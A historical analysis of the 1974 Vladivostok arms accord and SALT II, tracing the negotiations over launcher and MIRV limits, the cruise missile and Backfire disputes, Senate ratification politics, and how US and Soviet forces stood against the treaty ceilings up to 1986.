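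Kissinger also feared that the two governments would fail to turn the accord into a treaty. He said there were "a thousand ways to hang up the agreement" before the next summit, and Soviet leaders might stall if they believed that the United States had no chance of reaching the accord's levels. This reasoning has some merit, because Moscow was giving up launchers and its claim to compensation for American bases in return for a limit on American forces. It had no reason to make these concessions if Congress would impose a limit anyway. Ford thought the same pressure had helped at Vladivostok, where he told Brezhnev that he would soon have to decide on the American defense budget.

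But this argument shows only that, to keep Moscow interested, the United States had to look able and willing to build until the treaty was signed. The country did not need to fill the ceiling by having 2,400 launchers in service in 1985.

Further talks were another reason to stay at the ceiling. Schlesinger suggested that Ford tell the public he wanted reductions and hoped to induce the Soviet Union to make them, but would not reduce unilaterally. With 2,400 as the baseline, that promise could cover the old B-52s and Polaris missiles that the Pentagon had planned to retire to save money. Retiring them could now look like a concession to the Soviet Union with nothing in return.

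### How Soviet leaders talked about the limits

Brezhnev accepted the American right to 2,400 launchers but hoped the United States would not use it. According to the Defense Department, Kissinger reported in October that Brezhnev would concede the right for 1985 but "would expect us to agree not to exercise" it. Brezhnev asked for a private letter at Vladivostok for the same purpose. Kissinger's fear that Moscow would lose interest in a treaty if American forces were shrinking could still have been right, because a government can want its rival to stay below a limit and yet refuse to make concessions for that limit if the rival's forces will shrink anyway. But Brezhnev's requests make it hard to believe that Moscow needed the United States to have the last 200 launchers it was allowed.

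The Soviet Union was already above 2,400, so only 1,320 could have become a level for it to reach. In the American accounts, the closest Soviet parallel to Ford's reasoning is Moscow's refusal to limit MIRVed heavy missiles to 200, a number it did not expect to exceed. Kissinger blamed the Soviet generals, who, he told the council, "would not give up rights to have more". He thought this was stupid and that generals were probably the same everywhere. The generals were keeping a right in case it became useful, as Schlesinger had recommended in October. Keeping that right would cost no money until they used it, whereas Ford's obligation would cost money every year.

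According to Ford at the press conference, Brezhnev opened by saying that both countries had an obligation not to indulge in an arms race and should cap their spending. Ford, by contrast, described an obligation to keep up. All of this evidence comes from Americans recounting what Soviet leaders told them in meetings. Brezhnev did not have to defend a defense budget before an elected legislature or a free press, so his planners could have adopted 1,320 as a goal without leaving a public record of it.

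### The charge that the accord licensed a build-up

Critics who wanted opposite things quickly attacked the accord. Jackson called the ceiling of 2,400 too high and wanted Congress to send the accord back for renegotiation, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Nuclear treaty support sought*. Schlesinger found Jackson's objection unreasonable, since Jackson had always argued for equal totals and Ford had obtained them. But equal totals could have been lower, and earlier in 1974 Schlesinger's own department had favored 1,700, which would have cut several hundred Soviet launchers while letting the United States complete its planned programs.

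Writers who favored disarmament objected that the limits would not constrain either country for years. Doty (1975) observed in *Strategic Arms Limitation After SALT I* that both countries could go on building most of what they planned before they reached the limits. Alva Myrdal, who had led Sweden's delegation to the disarmament talks in Geneva, gave her 1976 book *The Game of Disarmament* the subtitle *How the United States and Russia Run the Arms Race*.

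The legal scholars Firmage and Henry gave the most specific warning. In *Vladivostok and Beyond*, they calculated that the Soviet Union could replace 1,320 of its 1,410 silo missiles with larger MIRVed ones and raise its land-based warheads from 1,410 to 6,700 or more. The United States would then have to enlarge its own missiles, which they called "another huge jump in the arms race", or persuade Moscow to phase out land-based missiles. They preferred a phase-out but also wanted full development of the B-1 and the Trident. The danger they described came from limiting the number of missiles but not their size, accuracy or warheads, and it did not depend on anyone feeling obliged to build up to a ceiling.

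Kissinger's talking points for 2 December listed the main charges, and the administration answered them there and in the paper it sent to editors:

| Charge | Administration's answer |
|---|---|
| The launcher limit is too high, requires only trivial Soviet cuts and provides for an American build-up. | It is far below what both sides could build, and any Soviet cut sets a precedent. |
| The MIRV limit is "astonishingly high" and forces a massive build-up. | It fits a minimum program that the United States needs for its own security. |
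| The accord does not limit throw-weight. | The United States may match Soviet throw-weight if it wants to. |
| Competition will move from numbers to quality. | True, but quality is most dangerous when numbers can grow too. |
| The leaders negotiated in haste. | The accord is the product of all the talks since 1972. |

The answers about numbers relied mostly on forecasts of what the Soviet Union would otherwise have built, which Colby had warned were open to attack. Kissinger also made a forecast of warheads for 1985. Under the accord he expected the Soviet Union to have 8,000 or 9,000, fewer than the American total of roughly 11,000, but without it he expected a Soviet total of 11,000 to 20,000. Even if he was right, such a forecast rebuts only the charge that the limits permitted too much, not the charge that they would force a build-up. Ford's talk of an obligation supported the second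 charge.

A better argument for the accord was that it reduced uncertainty. Without it, an American planner would have to prepare for the 3,300 launchers in the highest intelligence forecast. With the ceiling, the worst case was 2,400, unless the Soviet Union cheated. Kissinger said that the agreed ceilings would govern the arms race and that fear of what the other side might do would no longer fuel it. He was right that a known limit removes the reason to prepare for 3,300, but a cautious planner will assume that the other side will fill the limit, and will want enough forces to face 2,400 launchers even if the other side never builds them. If planners in both countries think this way, each country has a reason to build up to the ceiling. This would matter most for MIRVs, where the Soviet Union was only starting.

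The administration's claims about cost also contradicted one another. Kissinger assured critics that the limits did not involve spending beyond what the country had already planned, and Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wrote in their fact sheet that the agreement itself "requires no additional programs". Both statements are correct if the United States only carried out its existing plans, but those plans led to somewhere between 1,976 and about 2,250 launchers. Reaching the ceiling of 2,400 would take extra money, even if only to keep old bombers and submarines in service. It is hard to see how Ford could promise both to stay up to the ceiling and to avoid additional spending.

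Kissinger's aides Lodal and Sonnenfeldt told him in a covering memo that the press conferences by Ford and Schlesinger contained inaccuracies that might mislead, and advised the White House not to send out the transcripts. They did not list the inaccuracies, but they called the budgetary effect of the two limits "an extremely complex subject" and said they had chosen a "less arguable statement" about it for the fact sheet.

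Kissinger told those who wanted lower limits that they were really asking for a bigger defense budget, because only a dramatic American build-up would give Moscow a reason to accept lower numbers. At a press conference on 7 December, he said that if Congress wanted to renegotiate, it should also vote up to $10 billion for new arms. Within a week, the administration had argued both that the ceiling it had obtained required a strong defense budget and that a lower one would have required an even larger budget. The two arguments are consistent, but if both were accepted, no outcome of the talks would justify spending less.

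Similarly, General Brown appeared to favor building up American forces within the limits until the two countries could agree on reductions, according to *U.S. view of Vladivostok* (1974) in the New Zealand newspaper *The Press*. He did not say which forces he meant. In October he had told Ford that the United States already had more MIRV capacity than it needed.

### The price of Senate support for SALT II

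Carter needed the Senate's consent to SALT II in 1979, and senators who wanted more defense spending could make it a condition of their support. According to the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs had similarly gone along with the SALT I talks on the condition that development of new strategic weapons continue. A speaker in a 1979 broadcast held by the American Archive of Public Broadcasting recalled supporting SALT I because Nixon had firmly committed to modernization, including the Trident, the MX, the cruise missile and the B-1. The speaker complained that every program promised "in order to get SALT I" had since been canceled, delayed or stretched out.

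Carter's officials said the United States would need new weapons even with the treaty. Defense Secretary Harold Brown estimated that the treaty would save $30 billion over ten years compared with having no treaty, but said the country would still need to expand its strategic programs, according to Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact*. The treaty left the United States free to build a new Trident missile, a mobile land-based missile and cruise missiles. In another speech, quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the administration said that without SALT the country would need all the planned increases and many more.

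Kissinger, by then out of office, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 31 July 1979 that he could support ratification only if Congress and the president first committed themselves to a larger defense program (*The SALT II Treaty*, 1979). He wanted Congress to authorize a supplemental budget and a revised five-year plan, and to begin appropriating the money, before the Senate gave its consent. If the administration could not produce a program that year, he said, the Senate should wait until the next session. He considered assurances that the president would go ahead with weapons such as the MX after ratification "not enough".

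His explanation to the senators echoed 1974: "If we want equality, we must build to equality." But he no longer meant equality in launchers, and he called the treaty's reduction in Soviet launchers irrelevant to America's strategic problems because the danger came from warheads. He expected Soviet ICBM warheads to increase from 3,200 to more than 6,000 while the treaty was in force, and Soviet warheads of all kinds to approach 12,000 by 1985. In 1974 he had predicted 8,000 or 9,000 under the Vladivostok limits and at least 11,000 without them. His 1979 forecast with SALT II was within the range he had earlier predicted without any agreement, although he may have counted warheads differently the two times.

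The spending Kissinger asked for had little to do with filling SALT ceilings. Time's *Kissinger’s testimony helps concentrate an emerging consensus* reported that he proposed no new weapons systems but wanted to speed up the MX, the Trident and the air-launched cruise missile, improve tactical nuclear weapons, and expand conventional forces and the navy. SALT did not limit conventional forces or the size of the navy. The treaty gave senators leverage because they could withhold their votes until Carter agreed to spend more.

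Kissinger also wanted the money first because, he told the senators, the Soviets would accuse the United States of violating the spirit of the agreement if it waited. He now worried that a treaty would discourage the United States from building the weapons it permitted, whereas in December 1974 he and Ford had treated an agreed limit as a reason to build up to it.

Others also demanded more defense spending. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, said that his support for the treaty depended on Carter's vigorous backing for such spending, according to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*. The Joint Chiefs recommended increasing the Pentagon's budget by 5 percent after inflation; Carter had already committed to 3 percent. Time calculated that the Chiefs' request would probably add more than $6 billion to proposed 1980 outlays of $122.7 billion. "We'll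 work out the dollars if that will get the treaty," a senior administration aide told the magazine. By August, the debate had shifted from the treaty's terms to American defense programs, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Kissinger*.

It is uncertain how much of this spending the treaty would have caused. Carter's officials said they needed their planned increases anyway, and Kissinger denied that he was making the spending a condition for approving SALT; he said the issue was what the country needed for its long-term security. The treaty most plausibly affected the difference between the 3 percent that Carter had promised and the 5 percent that the Chiefs wanted, because senators could use their votes to bargain over it.

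In *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, dated 17 December, Carter (1979) thanked the senators for praising what he and Harold Brown had said about the five-year defense program, then turned to their doubts about the treaty. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan later that month, and the Senate never voted on SALT II, so the senators never had to decide whether Carter's defense program was large enough to earn their support.

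## How the 1974 numbers shaped SALT II

The two main numbers in the aide-mémoire that Kissinger gave Dobrynin in December 1974 dominated the next five years of bargaining, although the document was only guidance for drafting a treaty. Neither country had ratified it, and Ford lost the presidency two years later. Delegations in Geneva began working from the numbers in early 1975 and, according to the Federation of American Scientists, agreed on many limits in a joint draft. They could not agree on American cruise missiles or on a new Soviet bomber that Americans called the Backfire.

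### Cruise missiles and the Backfire

Both disputes were about which weapons counted against the ceilings. American officials said that the 1974 rule, which counted each longer-range missile on a bomber as a launcher, applied only to ballistic missiles. Gromyko, who had been at Vladivostok, replied that the text made no exception for cruise missiles. He had a good case on the wording, as Lodal had warned.

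By March 1977 the Soviet Union had a milder proposal, which Gromyko explained to Cyrus Vance, President Carter's Secretary of State (the Soviet transcript is in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Talks Between A.A.Gromyko and Cyrus Vance*, 1977). A B-52 carrying cruise missiles with ranges of 600 to 2,500 kilometers would count as one MIRVed missile toward the limit of 1,320, and a B-1 would count as three. Moscow wanted to ban cruise missiles with longer ranges, as well as any based at sea or on land with a range above 600 kilometers. In July 1975 it had also offered to count every missile of a type as MIRVed if it had tested that type with MIRVs even once. American analysts would then not have had to guess what each silo held, but Gromyko made the offer conditional on a deal over cruise missiles.

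The Soviets called the Backfire a medium-range bomber, which would not count as a launcher. Some Americans replied that it could reach the United States by refueling in the air. Gromyko said that by that argument any American Phantom fighter was a strategic bomber too. The dispute mattered because there could be hundreds of Backfires. One option before Ford's National Security Council, according to minutes published by the State Department, combined a launcher ceiling of 2,300 with a separate limit of 300 to 400 Backfires. If 400 Backfires had counted toward the 2,400 ceiling, the Soviet Union would have had to scrap 400 other launchers, in addition to the 100 it already had to give up.

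In February 1976 the Ford administration offered to complete the Vladivostok agreement and to restrict sea-launched cruise missiles until January 1979 under an interim agreement (Scowcroft, 1976, *National Security Council Meeting on SALT*). The offer did not end the deadlock. Washington eventually conceded that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber, a position that Croker (2012) concluded would be very difficult to reverse in later talks.

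### Carter's proposal for deeper cuts

Carter took office in January 1977 wanting much lower limits. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the State Department's volume on SALT II quotes him on "wiping the slate clean of the packages Kissinger put forward". Brezhnev objected in a letter of 25 February. According to the Office of the Historian's *January–May 1977*, Carter remembered the letter's tone as harsh and thought the main reason was his proposals for cuts far below the Vladivostok levels.

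Vance previewed the plan for the Soviet ambassador, Dobrynin, on 21 March. According to Dobrynin's record of the meeting, *Memorandum of Conversation, Ambassador Dobrynin with Secretary of State Cyrus Vance* (1977), Vance said that the two countries should begin real reductions instead of setting limits close to what they already had or planned to have. Critics of the Vladivostok accord had been saying much the same since 1974. Dobrynin answered that the plan gave no real basis for an agreement and asked what the Soviet Union would get in exchange. Malcolm Toon, the American ambassador in Moscow, also told Vance, "This bird won't fly," according to The Foreign Service Journal (2011).

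Vance handed Gromyko the text in Moscow on 28 March. Under what he called the comprehensive proposal, each country would have accepted these limits:

- **Launchers:** 1,800 to 2,000.
- **MIRVed missiles:** 1,100 to 1,200.
- **MIRVed ICBMs:** 550.
- **Modern heavy ICBMs:** 150.
- **New ICBMs:** no new types, no mobile launchers and no improvements to existing missiles, with at most six test flights a year for ICBMs and six for submarine missiles.
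- **Cruise missiles:** none with a range above 2,500 kilometers, and among aircraft only heavy bombers could carry those with a range above 600.
- **Backfire:** not counted, provided that the Soviet Union never deployed it as a strategic weapon.

Vance also brought a fallback proposal. It kept the limits of 2,400 and 1,320 and left cruise missiles and the Backfire for later talks.

The United States had 2,150 launchers at the time, according to Vance, and the Soviet Union had about 2,500. Carter (1977), in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, told reporters that deep cuts would affect both countries about equally, while a shallow cut to 2,200 would hurt the Soviets much more. The arithmetic supports only the second claim:

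| Launcher ceiling | United States must give up | Soviet Union must give up |
|---|---|---|
| 2,200 | 0 | 300 |
| 2,000 | 150 | 500 |
| 1,800 | 350 | 700 |

Even at 1,800, the Soviet Union would have given up twice as many launchers as the United States.

The limits on land-based missiles were more lopsided. The United States already had about 550 Minuteman IIIs and would have kept them all. The Soviet Union was expected to pass 550 later. In a memo in the National Security Archive's *SALT and Other Arms Control Issues Addressed in Moscow* (1977), Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, ordered a study of when that would happen. The Soviet Union would also have had to give up about half of its 308 heavy missile launchers. The United States had no modern heavy missiles and offered in return to cancel the planned MX.

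The limit on MIRVed missiles of all kinds would have required the United States to give up more, as Vance pointed out to Dobrynin. It would have allowed 86 to 186 fewer of these missiles than the 1,286 in Kissinger's October 1974 plan.

### The Soviet refusal

Gromyko asked Vance what stability there could be if each new administration threw everything the two countries had agreed "into the bin". He refused to let the Americans correct the Vladivostok terms, and he objected that leaving out cruise missiles would only shift the arms race to a new area. He said Washington was offering the Soviet Union "what already belongs to us" when it promised not to count the Backfire.

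He left room for reductions, which the two countries could discuss once the new treaty was in force, or even begin while it ran, if it settled the cruise missile question. But large cuts would have to take account of geography, American forward bases and the nuclear weapons of America's allies. Brezhnev had accepted equal ceilings at Vladivostok without getting compensation for any of these, so reopening the ceiling meant renegotiating those concessions too. Gromyko now wondered aloud whether the Soviet Union had conceded too much.

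On 30 March he told Vance that the proposals rested on "a violation of the Vladivostok understanding" and that the Soviet Union could not accept them under any conditions. That evening Brezhnev called them "unconstructive and one-sided", according to Vance's memoirs, which the Office of the Historian quotes. Vance had expected objections to particular figures and perhaps a counterproposal, but he got neither.

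Carter said he would "hang tough". He did not want a "superficial ratification of rules by which we can continue the arms race", and he warned that he might have to commit himself to more new weapons if the Soviets were not negotiating in good faith. In private, the administration began looking for a compromise. In a memo dated 11 April, Brzezinski still preferred the comprehensive proposal, but he also asked which parts of it, such as a limit on MIRVed ICBMs, the administration could add to the fallback.

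When Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva in May, Gromyko complained that the American positions would still change "the balance of interests found during the Vladivostok meeting", according to the State Department. They did agree to have a treaty lasting until 1985, with a protocol. The protocol became a short-term agreement on matters they could not yet settle for the longer term, including mobile ICBMs and cruise missiles based at sea or on land. The package also included a joint statement of principles for the next round of talks.

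### The limits in the 1979 treaty

Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. According to the text in the American Presidency Project's *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, each limit on MIRVs sat inside a larger one:

- **All launchers:** 2,400 when the treaty entered into force, then 2,250 from 1 January 1981. Each country had until the end of that year to finish dismantling the excess.
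- **MIRVed missiles and bombers with long-range cruise missiles:** 1,320 together. "Long-range" meant above 600 kilometers.
- **MIRVed missiles alone:** 1,200.
- **MIRVed ICBMs alone:** 820.
- **Heavy ICBMs:** no additional launchers. The treaty also settled what "heavy" meant, which the 1972 negotiators had failed to do: any ICBM larger than the Soviet SS-19 in launch-weight or throw-weight.
- **Warheads per missile:** no more than the largest number tested on that type by 1 May 1979. The limit for any submarine missile was fourteen.
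- **New ICBMs:** one new light type for each country, with at most ten warheads.

The treaty would have let the United States build the MX as its one new type of missile. To stop either country from passing off a second new missile as an old one, the negotiators defined a new type as one that differed from existing missiles by more than 5 percent in length, diameter, launch weight or throw-weight, or that had a different fuel or number of stages.

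The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979) lists the warhead limits for individual missiles: ten for the Soviet SS-18 (the modern heavy missile), six for the SS-19 and four for the SS-17. The United States had tested the Minuteman III with seven warheads but promised to keep it at three.

The treaty also included Gromyko's 1975 offer on counting. Once a country had tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, and so did every launcher of a type that had held a MIRVed missile.

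| Limit for each country | Vladivostok, 1974 | US proposal, March 1977 | SALT II, 1979 | Change from 1974 | Change from March 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers | 2,400 | 1,800–2,000 | 2,400, then 2,250 | 150 lower (6%) | 250–450 higher (13–25%) |
| MIRVed missiles | 1,320 | 1,100–1,200 | 1,200 | 120 lower (9%) | 0–100 higher (0–9%) |
| MIRVed missiles and cruise missile bombers | no joint limit | no joint limit | 1,320 | new limit | new limit |
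| MIRVed ICBMs | no separate limit | 550 | 820 | new limit | 270 higher (49%) |
| Heavy ICBMs | no additional launchers | 150 | no additional launchers (308 Soviet) | none | 158 higher (105%) |
| New ICBM types | no number set | none | one | new limit | one more |

The changes from 1977 use the final launcher limit of 2,250.

SALT II kept the figure of 1,320 but applied it to bombers as well as missiles. A country with the full 1,200 MIRVed missiles could have 120 bombers with long-range cruise missiles. In October 1977, while the terms were still under negotiation, The Press' *Unscheduled summit talks ‘save S.A.L.T.’* (1977) described this allowance as a concession to the United States, although the Air Force wanted to arm 200 bombers this way. The treaty let existing types of bomber carry up to twenty such missiles each, so 120 bombers could carry 2,400, enough to use up the entire launcher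 ceiling on the Soviet reading of the 1974 text.

The limit of 820 was also the result of a trade. Gromyko accepted it after Carter assured him that there would be no lower limit on how many of the 820 could be heavy missiles, according to the State Department. This protected the right that Brezhnev had refused to give up at Vladivostok. It also had a large effect on the number of warheads the Soviet Union could deploy. Suppose that it had filled each limit on MIRVed ICBMs with as many SS-18s as possible and used SS-19s for the rest, with ten and six warheads each:

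| Terms | SS-18s | SS-19s | Soviet warheads on MIRVed ICBMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vladivostok, 1974 | 308 | 1,012 | 9,152 |
| US proposal, March 1977 | 150 | 400 | 3,900 |
| SALT II, 1979 | 308 | 512 | 6,152 |

The first row is an extreme case, because it leaves no MIRVs for submarines. The last row is consistent with what Kissinger forecast to the Senate, which was more than 6,000 Soviet ICBM warheads under the treaty. By this measure, SALT II permitted a third fewer warheads than the Vladivostok terms, though its launcher ceiling was only 6 percent lower. SALT II permitted over 2,000 more warheads than Carter's proposal.

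### Anchor or one-sided offer

One explanation for the failure in 1977 is that the Vladivostok figures had become an anchor, an early number that later offers stay close to, an effect psychologists have also observed in experiments. The final launcher ceiling was much closer to 2,400 than to anything in Carter's proposal. The reuse of 1,320 is better evidence, because there was no obvious military reason for the limit on MIRVed missiles and cruise missile bombers together to equal the limit the two countries had earlier chosen for MIRVed missiles alone.

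But Brezhnev had already held out for 2,400 Soviet launchers in October 1974, before the two sides had agreed on any number, and the size of the existing Soviet force explains his position at least as well as anchoring does. Attachment to the 1974 numbers also doesn't explain why Moscow rejected Vance's fallback proposal, which included both. Gromyko was defending the whole bargain as he understood it, including limits on cruise missiles.

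The other explanation for the Soviet refusal is that Carter made a one-sided offer and presented it badly. Oyos, a historian, argues that Soviet leaders resented his attempt to discard years of careful work, his criticism of their human rights record and his decision to publicize the proposals before sending them to Moscow. (He also writes that the more modest American offer included a ten percent cut, but the text Vance delivered kept the Vladivostok figures.) Carter said he had no evidence that human rights had affected the refusal, though he could not rule it out.

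The manner of the offer may explain why Brezhnev was so angry and made no counterproposal. It is less convincing as the main reason for the refusal, because Dobrynin had already objected to the terms when Vance described them privately on 21 March. The final treaty also suggests that the terms mattered more. Washington gave the most ground on heavy missiles and MIRVed ICBMs, where its proposal would have made the Soviet Union give up a great deal and the United States little. Vladivostok had also set no figure for these to negotiate from. On MIRVed missiles as a whole, where the cuts fell more heavily on the United States, the two sides settled on 1,200, the top of Carter's range.

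Moscow did accept one cut that applied only to its own forces. According to Time's *Vance and Gromyko work on the last details of an arms pact*, the Soviet Union would have to trim about 300 launchers to get below 2,250, while the United States, with about 2,150, could add some. Moscow could therefore tolerate a one-sided cut if it was modest and the rest of the package was attractive enough.

On balance, the terms of Carter's proposal explain Moscow's refusal better than anchoring on the 1974 numbers does. The numbers mattered more as a baseline for later bargaining. Because both governments had agreed to 2,400, Moscow could present its opposition to deep cuts as loyalty to the agreement, and Washington had to offer something in return for every launcher cut below that figure. Dobrynin wrote in his memoirs that by pursuing drastic reductions Carter "let go of the bird in his hand". That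 criticism is fair only if a treaty was within easy reach in early 1977, but the two sides still disagreed about cruise missiles, and Carter's fallback proposal did not settle the issue.

The 1974 text also gave Moscow a reason to put off reductions, because it left them to talks that would begin as late as 1980–81. At Vienna, Carter asked Brezhnev to cut strategic arms by 5 percent a year over the life of the treaty, according to Oyos, but Brezhnev refused. Five such cuts would have lowered a ceiling of 2,250 to about 1,700, below even Carter's 1977 proposal.

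### Observance without ratification

Carter sent the treaty to the Senate on 22 June 1979, where 34 votes could block it. Critics still worried about throw-weight, because the treaty capped the size of individual missiles but did not give the two countries equal total throw-weight. Nineteen senators had put their doubts on record, so Carter might not have won enough votes even without the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. On 3 January 1980 he asked the Senate majority leader to delay consideration. His administration continued to discuss whether and when to try again, but the Senate never took the treaty up.

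Signing a treaty has some legal effect even without ratification. Each country had to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it made clear that it did not intend to become a party, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Both governments also made political promises. In 1980 President Carter said that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 President Reagan promised to do nothing to undercut the SALT agreements if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and the Soviet government again agreed to abide by the treaty.

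Reagan's promise was weaker than ratification. A country that promises not to undercut a treaty should not add launchers beyond the treaty's limits, but it is less clear that it must dismantle launchers it already has. This ambiguity mattered most for the reduction to 2,250, which would have required the Soviet Union to scrap launchers and the United States to scrap none.

Reagan accused the Soviet Union in 1984 and 1985 of violating its commitment to observe SALT II. In June 1985 he nevertheless extended the American policy of restraint, on the condition that Moscow showed comparable restraint and actively pursued arms reductions in Geneva. The treaty would have expired at the end of that year even if the Senate had approved it. Reagan ended the policy on 26 May 1986. He said he did not expect American forces to grow appreciably in number. He also said that, unless the threat changed significantly,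 the United States would not deploy more strategic launchers or ballistic missile warheads than the Soviet Union had.

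## What each side built under the limits, 1974 to 1986

When Reagan gave up the SALT II limits in May 1986, American and Soviet planners had worked with them for seven years, and with the Vladivostok numbers for more than eleven. Each country was almost exactly at some limits and far from others. The United States had 1,198 MIRVed missiles against a limit of 1,200, and the Soviet Union had 818 MIRVed ICBMs against a limit of 820. But the United States had over 300 fewer launchers in service than the final ceiling of 2,250 allowed, while the Soviet Union had never reduced its launchers to either the initial or the final ceiling.

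### What the two governments declared in 1979

At Vienna each government also signed a statement of how many weapons it had in every category that the treaty limited. This was a departure for Moscow. The Soviet Union traditionally released almost no information about its strategic forces, according to Norris and Cochran, in *US-USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946-1989*, a set of tables from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group. The figures for 18 June 1979 were:

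| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| – with MIRVs | 550 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 950 |
| – with MIRVs | 496 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| – with long-range cruise missiles | 3 | 0 |
| **All launchers** | **2,283** | **2,504** |
| **All MIRVed missiles** | **1,046** | **752** |

The governments had also agreed on figures for 1 November 1978. In the seven and a half months between the two dates, the Soviet Union put MIRVs on 48 more missiles, 32 on land and 16 at sea, while its launcher total stayed at 2,504. Its 950 submarine launchers were the maximum the 1972 agreement allowed after trade-ins.

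The American total is well above the 2,150 that Vance had given two years earlier. Most of the difference probably comes from bombers that no longer flew. The Air Force kept several hundred old B-52s in storage at Davis-Monthan Air Force Base in Arizona, and the treaty counted them the same way as bombers on alert. At the end of 1979 the active force had 343 B-52s, so about 230 of the 573 declared bombers were not in active service.

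Counting these stored aircraft changes who would have had to cut. By Vance's figure, a ceiling of 2,250 would have required no American cuts. By the treaty's count, the United States was 33 launchers over that ceiling, but it could have complied by cutting up bombers stored in Arizona. The Soviet Union would have had to dismantle 104 launchers to reach 2,400 and another 150 to reach 2,250, and many of those would have been working weapons.

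### Limits filled and limits left open

The best public tables for the start of 1986 are in *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter by Arkin, Burrows and colleagues in that year's yearbook from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The table below lists their figures, adjusted to the treaty's counting rules, alongside the declarations.

| SALT II limit | US, June 1979 | US, early 1986 | Soviet Union, June 1979 | Soviet Union, early 1986 | Position in early 1986 |
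|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All launchers: 2,400, then 2,250 | 2,283 | 1,928 in service, up to about 2,240 with stored bombers | 2,504 | about 2,470 | US below, Soviet Union above |
| MIRVed missiles and cruise missile bombers: 1,320 | 1,049 | about 1,300 | 752 | 1,194 | US almost full, Soviet Union 126 short |
| MIRVed missiles: 1,200 | 1,046 | 1,198 | 752 | 1,154 | US full, Soviet Union 46 short |
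| MIRVed ICBMs: 820 | 550 | 550 | 608 | 818 | Soviet Union full, US 270 short |
| Heavy ICBMs: no additions to the Soviet 308 | 0 | 0 | 308 | 308 | Soviet Union full, US had none |

The 1,198 American missiles were 550 Minuteman IIIs, 288 Poseidons and 360 Trident Is. The 818 Soviet ICBMs were 150 SS-17s, 308 SS-18s and 360 SS-19s. Another 336 Soviet missiles, on submarines, were counted as having MIRVs. Some of these were SS-N-18s that carried only one warhead, but the treaty counted every missile of a type that had flown with MIRVs.

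The American launcher total under the treaty was somewhere between 1,928 and about 2,240. Arkin and colleagues list 1,017 ICBMs, 648 submarine missiles and 324 bombers, or 1,989 altogether. But 61 of the bombers were FB-111s, medium-range aircraft that SALT did not count, which leaves 1,928. The list also omits the stored B-52s. If the Air Force had still owned all 573 bombers it declared in 1979, the treaty total would have been 2,238, twelve below the ceiling. Even then, the last 300 launchers would have been mostly aircraft that the Air Force had already withdrawn from service, so the United States had not built or kept a working force to fill the ceiling.

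The Soviet total consists of 1,373 ICBMs, 944 submarine missiles and about 150 to 160 bombers. It excludes 39 old missiles on Golf-class diesel submarines, which the treaty did not count.

Neither country filled the MIRV limit in its original form. The Vladivostok limit of 1,320 applied to missiles alone, and in early 1986 the United States was 122 missiles short of it and the Soviet Union was 166 short. They did fill the tighter limits of 1979. The United States came close to 1,320 only because SALT II also counted bombers carrying cruise missiles.

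The American missile force was also slow to reach its limit. In the tables of Norris and Cochran, the number of American missiles with MIRVs grew like this:

| End of year | Minuteman III | Poseidon and Trident I | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 450 | 352 | 802 |
| 1979 | 550 | 496 | 1,046 |
| 1983 | 550 | 568 | 1,118 |
| 1984 | 550 | 616 | 1,166 |
| 1985 | 550 | 648 | 1,198 |

The final total was 88 below the 1,286 in the program Kissinger had described to Ford in October 1974, and 252 below the 1,450 in the Pentagon plan Lodal and Sonnenfeldt had cited that December. The Pentagon had hoped to reach 1,450 by 1983, but it had 1,118 that year.

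The Soviet ICBM force reached its limit sooner and then stopped growing. It had 818 missiles with MIRVs by the end of 1984, and the same tables list 6,420 warheads on all Soviet ICBMs at the end of that year and of each of the next two. Soviet warheads at sea rose from 2,646 to 2,888 over the same two years.

The Soviet Union also approached two smaller limits. Brezhnev had assured Carter at Vienna that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfire bombers a year, and in 1984 and 1985 it built slightly fewer. It was also expanding the missile defense around Moscow to the full 100 launchers that the ABM Treaty permitted. The United States was also allowed 100 but had none, having closed its only site in the 1970s.

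### Old weapons out, new weapons in

A country that has reached a limit can still deploy new weapons if it removes old ones. The United States reached its limit on MIRVed missiles in 1985, as new Trident submarines with 24 missiles each joined older Poseidon submarines with 16 each.

| Change | Missiles added or removed | Total with MIRVs |
|---|---|---|
| Before the *Alaska*, 1985 | | 1,190 |
| The *Alaska*, the seventh Trident submarine, begins sea trials | +24 | 1,214 |
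| The Navy retires the *Sam Rayburn* | –16 | 1,198 |
| The *Nevada*, the eighth, begins sea trials in May 1986 | +24 | 1,222 |
| The Navy retires the *Nathan Hale* and the *Nathaniel Greene* | –32 | 1,190 |

Reagan announced the first of these exchanges in June 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). The Navy took the *Sam Rayburn*, later a moored training ship, out of service on 16 September, two days before the *Alaska* began its trials. Retiring only one submarine for the *Nevada* would have left 1,206 missiles, which was over the limit. John Poindexter, Reagan's national security adviser, explained in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that the Navy would have to retire two Poseidon submarines.

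Reagan retired both submarines, but in the same announcement he dropped the policy of observing SALT. According to a 1986 fact sheet at the Reagan Library, the retirements would keep the country in technical observance for the time being. The White House said it was retiring them to save money. That explanation is plausible for at least one of them, the *Nathaniel Greene*. It had run aground in the Irish Sea in April and suffered major damage, according to *Nuclear weapons*, a chapter by Norris, Cochran and colleagues in SIPRI's 1987 yearbook.

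The second exchange reduced the number of warheads as well as missiles. The *Nevada* added 192 warheads, at eight per Trident I missile, and removing the two old submarines subtracted 320, at ten per Poseidon, so the American submarine total fell by 128 that year.

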